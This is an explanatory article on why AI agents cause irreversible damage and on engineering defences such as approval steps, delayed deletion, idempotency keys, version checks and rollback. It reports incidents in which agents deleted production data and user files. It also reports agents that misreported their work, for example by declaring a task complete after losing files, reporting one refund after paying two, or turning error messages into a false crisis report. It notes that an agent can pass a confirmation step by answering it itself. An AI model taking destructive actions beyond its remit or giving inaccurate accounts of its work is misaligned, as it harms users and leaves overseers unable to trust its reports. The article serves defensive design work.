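Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions is typing the name of the volume, but an agent can do that. Several commenters on Hacker News similarly objected that if the service had asked "are you sure?", the agent would probably have answered yes. Approval by email or text message works only if the agent can't read the messages.

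In a more informative version, deletion takes two steps. One commenter described building services in which the first request only returns a list of what the deletion would affect and a code that authorises only that deletion. The agent or a person then sends the code to carry it out. An agent could still complete both steps, but it would first read that the volume serves production, which might change its next action. If only a person can send the code, the agent can't delete anything alone.

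People may approve requests without reading them, especially if nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 100 are deletions, and one of those deletions is a mistake. If the harness asks the user to approve every command, the mistake is one of 10,000 requests. If it asks only about deletions, the mistake is one of 100, and the user is probably more likely to notice it. Microsoft's red team exploited this tendency, but in deliberate attacks rather than ordinary use.

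The wording of an approval request also matters. The PocketOS command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and didn't show that it held three months of car bookings, so even an attentive person might have approved it. The Supabase command looked like a comparison, so a filter that required approval only for commands containing "delete" or "drop" would have let it through. The service can describe a command's effect better than the agent can, because it has a record of which applications use a volume.

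After his loss, Grigorev stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan himself and carries out any destructive step by hand. This works for weekly changes, but it would remove much of the benefit of an agent that makes hundreds of changes a day.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, the service hides the data at once but keeps it for a while before erasing it. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletion requests from software as well as from its website. Ta Nea describes the change as a confirmation requirement, but Railway's own statement describes a delay. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so with this delay he could have reversed the deletion the same afternoon.

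The delay before permanent deletion has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes an investor whose agent deleted 15 years of family photographs while organising a computer desktop. He recovered them because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Keeping deleted data takes up storage and can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased promptly.

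Delayed deletion also covers only the kinds of deletion its designers anticipated. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data inside a live database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. Someone replied that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway's safeguards cover. The Supabase reset likewise emptied tables inside a database that still existed, so a delay on deleting the whole database wouldn't have helped.

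A separate backup can protect against both kinds of loss, provided the agent's credentials can't delete it. PocketOS's recent backups were tied to the volume they were meant to protect, and Grigorev's snapshots were deleted along with his database. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor, William Baude, recovered his deleted lecture notes through Dropbox, an online storage service.

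The failure at Mastiff shows that backups need testing, and Grigorev now plans regular trial restorations. Backups also need to be recent, since restoring from a nightly one can lose almost a day of bookings. Even a complete backup doesn't help until someone restores it. According to Railway, off-site copies existed the whole time, but the rental companies still had to get through Saturday without three months of bookings.

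## Outdated state, half-finished work and repeated actions

An agent can work on the right system, with the right permissions, and still do damage because its context no longer matches the external state. Someone else may change a record after the agent reads it. A call may take effect even though its reply is lost. A sequence of calls may stop halfway, or a restart may erase the agent's record of what it has already done. These failures can start without a reasoning error, since the model may respond sensibly to everything it can read.

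### A refund paid twice

The shop's agent refunds the $54.04 twice when the refund tool times out after the payment company has already sent the money. The model gets the same error as it would if the request had never arrived, so it calls the tool again. The payment company treats the second call as a new request and sends another $54.04. The context now contains one failed call and one successful one, so the agent reports a single refund.

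A unique request key, called an idempotency key, prevents the second payment. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key for this refund, such as `refund-return-4471`, and sends it with the request. The payment company stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the company returns the stored result and moves no money. The harness should create the key because a model might write a new one for each attempt.

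The harness can also check the postcondition before it retries, by searching the ledger for a refund for this return. If the refund exists, the harness reports to the model that the call succeeded. If it doesn't, the harness sends the request again with the same key. But some systems take a while to show new entries, so a refund may exist even when the search finds nothing. The check therefore needs a third possible result, "unknown", after which the harness waits and checks again.

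The key protects against a slow ledger if the payment company supports keys. The check helps where keys aren't available and can also detect a refund that went through for the wrong amount.

### Testing checks before retries

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested this combination in a simulation. In one task, an agent had to create a customer account, activate it and send one welcome message, and in the other it had to record an invoice. The simulated tools sometimes timed out after carrying out a request, returned old data, completed only part of a change, or rejected a change because something else had altered the record. At the highest fault level, the chance of a timeout was 35%.

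The same small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, ran each task 25 times at each fault level with each method, or 300 runs in total. One method retried immediately after an error, while the other checked the postcondition first and used request keys.

| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, immediate retry | Runs with duplicates, check first | Success, immediate retry | Success, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
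| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Duplicates fell in every setting. The paper reports all six reductions as significant, but only four reach the usual 5% threshold by its own figures. The improvement in task success is significant only for the customer task at the highest fault level.

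The success rates also show that a test can easily miss duplicates. With immediate retries at the highest fault level, the agent succeeded at 96% of invoice tasks, although 76% of the runs contained a repeated action. The customer task calls for exactly one welcome message, but its published success condition checks only that the account is active.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers told the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. An ordinary agent might check the account before retrying. The remaining duplicates are also puzzling. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that a check can read outdated data, but if the tools honoured the key, it should have blocked the resulting retry.

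The design of their keys may be part of the problem. Each key combines the agent, the action, its content and a block of time. If a block lasted an hour, a refund attempted at 10:59 and retried at 11:01 would have different keys, and the company would pay twice. Two genuine refunds with identical content in the same hour would share a key, so the company would pay only one. A key based on the return number avoids both errors.

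In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues found that immediate retries led to duplicates in about 42% of runs. Checking first and retrying only if the action seemed not to have happened reduced this to 28%, and checking without ever retrying reduced it to 20%. They conclude that the check matters more than the retry. The difference between 28% and 20% could be due to chance, but never retrying is reasonable for payments if a person can deal with the unresolved cases.

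### Records that change before the agent acts

An agent often leaves a long gap between reading a record and changing it. The model takes seconds to choose an action, and a customer may take much longer to answer a question. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines how an attacker can exploit this gap by changing something after the agent has checked it. A clerk or another agent can cause the same failure by accident.

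The risk grows with the wait. Suppose something changes a given order once an hour on average, at random times. The chance that it changes within $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-t}.$$

If the agent acts 30 seconds after reading the order, this is about 0.8%. If it waits 20 minutes for the customer to confirm, it is 28%. Asking for approval can therefore prevent one kind of mistake but make another more likely, unless the agent rereads the order afterwards.

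Even then, the order could change between the second reading and the write. A version check prevents the agent from writing over such a change. The database stores a version number with each order and increases it with every change. If the agent read version 7, it sends a request that applies only if the order is still at version 7. The database compares the versions and writes in one indivisible step, so nothing can change in between. If a clerk has since cancelled the return, the order is at version 8 and the database rejects the request. The harness can then give the model the updated order.

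Agents that operate websites by clicking usually can't check a page and click on it in a single operation. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that browsers don't offer one, so the page may change after an agent chooses a button and before it clicks. The paper proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before each action, which shortens this gap but doesn't eliminate it.

Version checks reject a change even if the clerk only corrected a phone number. They also protect only the records they cover, so an agent could still apply an old returns policy to an up-to-date order.

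### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new sub-folder. According to AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent went on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one. By Gupta's analysis, Windows renames a file if the destination folder doesn't exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the previous one. Only the last file was left.

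Gupta argues that the agent never checked whether the destination folder existed. In *Remediation*, the software engineer Vanlightly describes how it instead listed the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete. But that folder would be empty whether the files had been moved successfully or had all been lost. If the agent had looked for the first file in its new location before moving the others, it would have found the problem while they were still safe.

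The agent then tried to recover the files from the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that an agent in this position may be a poor choice to repair its own damage, because it would plan the repair from the same false record. A person or separate software should make the repair instead, using backups or a log of every operation.

This case rests on one user's account. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* lists one news report and links to Gupta's bug report, which includes what the entry calls a "purported record" of the session.

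An unverified post on Cursor's forum, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, describes a similar loss. The agent wrote a renaming loop for the bash shell but ran it in zsh, where it gave about 883 images the same name. Counting the files at the end would only have revealed the loss. Testing the loop on two files first, or using the move command's no-overwrite option, would have prevented most or all of it.

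### Undoing half-finished work

A sequence can also stop after some of its steps have taken effect, for example if the payment company rejects the refund after the agent has registered the return.

Databases avoid half-finished changes with transactions, which apply either every change in a group or none. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. The task "commits", or becomes final, only if its result meets the required conditions. Otherwise the system rolls back the task's effects by restoring an earlier state, or compensates for them with a new action that counteracts the old one, such as cancelling the registered return.

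*Cordon* (2026) uses rollback for local state and holds back external effects until the end. A transaction $T$ can commit only under three conditions:

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D).$$

The first condition is that the transaction fits $C_t$, which consists of the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. The second is that the external effects $E$ are still pending. The third is that the system can restore the local state, $W$ and $D$. In the shop, the refund and the confirmation email would wait in a queue while the harness checked the order. If the customer changed her mind, the harness would empty the queue and restore the database.

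Holding back effects works only if the agent can finish without their results. If a later step depends on whether a payment succeeded, the system has to release the payment early and compensate if something goes wrong afterwards.

Compensation can itself fail. A charge to recover the second $54.04 might not go through, and even if it did, the customer would see an unexpected charge on her statement. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to choose each compensating action and its inputs, because the model could invent either. A developer can avoid some of this risk by pairing each tool in advance with an action that reverses it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that compensation is hard when several agents act at once. For example, one agent may grant store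 credit by mistake, and another may spend it on a new order before the first can take it back.

Some actions can't be reversed. An agent can send a correction after an email, but it can't make the recipient forget the first message. It also can't take back a password or a customer's address it has disclosed, or recover a permanently deleted file if nobody has a copy. An agent should leave such actions until last, after the harness has checked everything they depend on.

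In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse by agents, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had caused no known harm. In 40% of the 180 cases with enough information, the user couldn't fully undo the damage. In 68% of the 152 cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People are more likely to report permanent losses, so these figures don't describe file errors in general.

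Existing undo features also miss many changes. Zhong and colleagues examined six agent products. One had no rollback, and in three others rollback covered only changes made with the built-in file tools. But 65% of the damage in their reports came from shell commands, such as those in Gupta's case.

Their own system, YoloFS, keeps every file change in a separate layer until the user accepts it, and takes snapshots that the agent can return to. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes appeared to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 99%, the same as with the ordinary setup, and the user was interrupted less often. This is good evidence for delaying changes to files, though 11 tasks is a small sample, and a file system can't hold back a payment or an email.

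Rollback is still rare in research on agents that run continuously. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 provided any form of it.

### Restarts, replacements and shutdowns

Many agents run in containers, which are packages of software that a platform such as Docker can stop and replace at any time. The agent inside may be waiting for a customer's answer or halfway through a refund when this happens.

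*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) studies this conflict in 433 open-source systems built with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. It compares the documentation of LangGraph and the container platforms to work out what a deployment must guarantee, then checks each system's code and settings for those guarantees.

Of the 265 systems that needed to keep conversations, paused runs or memories, 99 (37%) would lose them in a restart. If the platform replaced the container, as it does for an update, 110 (42%) would lose them, because 11 systems stored the information inside the container. Of 56 systems that pause for a person's decision, 23 would lose the paused run in a restart. After such a restart, the customer in the shop might confirm her refund and find that the agent had no record of asking her to.

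Shutdowns often don't leave enough time for running work to finish. LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds, but Docker by default kills the container after 10 seconds. All eight systems for which there was enough evidence to judge kept the 10-second limit.

An agent may not resume after an interruption even if the system saved its progress. Of 61 systems that ran agents in the background, 54 had no mechanism to resume an interrupted run, including 28 that saved their state. In one test, a run stayed marked "in progress" after a restart, although nothing was working on it.

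When an interrupted run resumes, the system may also repeat whatever it was doing when it stopped. Two of the systems tested resumed interrupted runs and repeated the last call to the model. In another, the researchers had to submit the request again, and the agent repeated an external action it had already taken. If the shop's harness stopped after issuing a refund but before saving the result, resuming the run could refund the customer twice. A request key prevents this only if the harness saves the key before sending the payment or can derive the same key again from the return number.

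To test their predictions, Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and caused restarts, replacements and crashes. Of 16 predicted failures, 14 occurred. The other two didn't because the downloaded software contained safeguards that weren't visible in the public files. Seven of eight predicted successes were confirmed, and the eighth test was inconclusive. The predictions are fairly reliable, but the percentages apply to public LangGraph projects. Projects qualified by including a container setup, so some may have few users.

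Developers fix these faults, but often incompletely. The team found 122 repairs in public code histories and judged that 80 fully solved the problem. Of 13 repairs meant to let running work finish before a shutdown, only 2 gave it enough time. In the other 11, developers told the agent to finish but left the 10-second limit in place.

### Errors that turn into plausible reports

A lost run or repeated payment does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu develops and uses. The assistant is built around OpenClaw, the agent involved in the inbox deletion, and runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures date from April to June 2026 and stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, while the automatic checks showed no problem.

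| Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour of the operating system or platform | 1 | An invalid character stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
| Design based on a false assumption | 4 | The software looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without a filter for five days |
| Error discarded or stripped of its cause | 5 | A digest failed for two days with the message "Bad Gateway", which hid an exhausted usage quota |
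| Error turned into false content | 4 | A model turned error messages into a report about an industry crisis |
| Missed operational step or faulty diagnosis | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

The false crisis began with a malformed character in web text. The character cut a request short, and the model's server returned an error. A logging fault then put the error messages where the research findings for the next step should have been. A second model, asked to find patterns in them, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to Wu as a routine digest. The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel so that no later model would read them as data.

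Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and considers it specific to systems that generate language. One of the four incidents doesn't quite fit that claim, because it was an ordinary script that filled a weekly review with leftover headings after a model call failed and recorded that the model had succeeded. A language model can make a false report more convincing, but conventional software can produce one too.

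In another incident, the agent saved a note about a finished task in `HEARTBEAT.md`, which OpenClaw reserves for instructions. Any text in this file makes the model answer with a short acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. The messaging software removes these acknowledgements, so Wu received no replies for 13 hours. Nothing warned the agent that writing to the file would change how the system behaved.

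The 60-day failure involved backups to an external drive. The operating system was blocking both the backup job and the tools Wu used to investigate. These tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. A refund check can go wrong the same way if the harness treats a failed ledger query as proof that no refund exists.

People discovered about 70% of the failures by noticing something odd in the assistant's output. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, partly because Wu selected silent failures, and a failure that a test caught would not have been silent. Wu also reviewed the system's daily automatic audit against 15 of the incidents. The audit would have prevented none of them in advance, but checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. For months, 67 of the audit's existing checks had run empty code and passed every time. Wu now tests each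 new check by deliberately causing the fault it should detect.

The incidents come from one system with one unusually attentive user. Wu classified them with Claude, which had helped to build the system and also drafted the paper, and no independent reviewer checked the classifications. The data leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so some failures may go unnoticed for more than 60 days. The proportions may therefore be very different in other systems, but the detailed accounts are useful evidence of how an error can be lost between components.

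A company can't read every message its agent sends, but it can compare records that the agent doesn't control. If the shop checked the payment company's ledger against its approved returns each day, it would find the second $54.04 refund even though the agent had reported only one refund.
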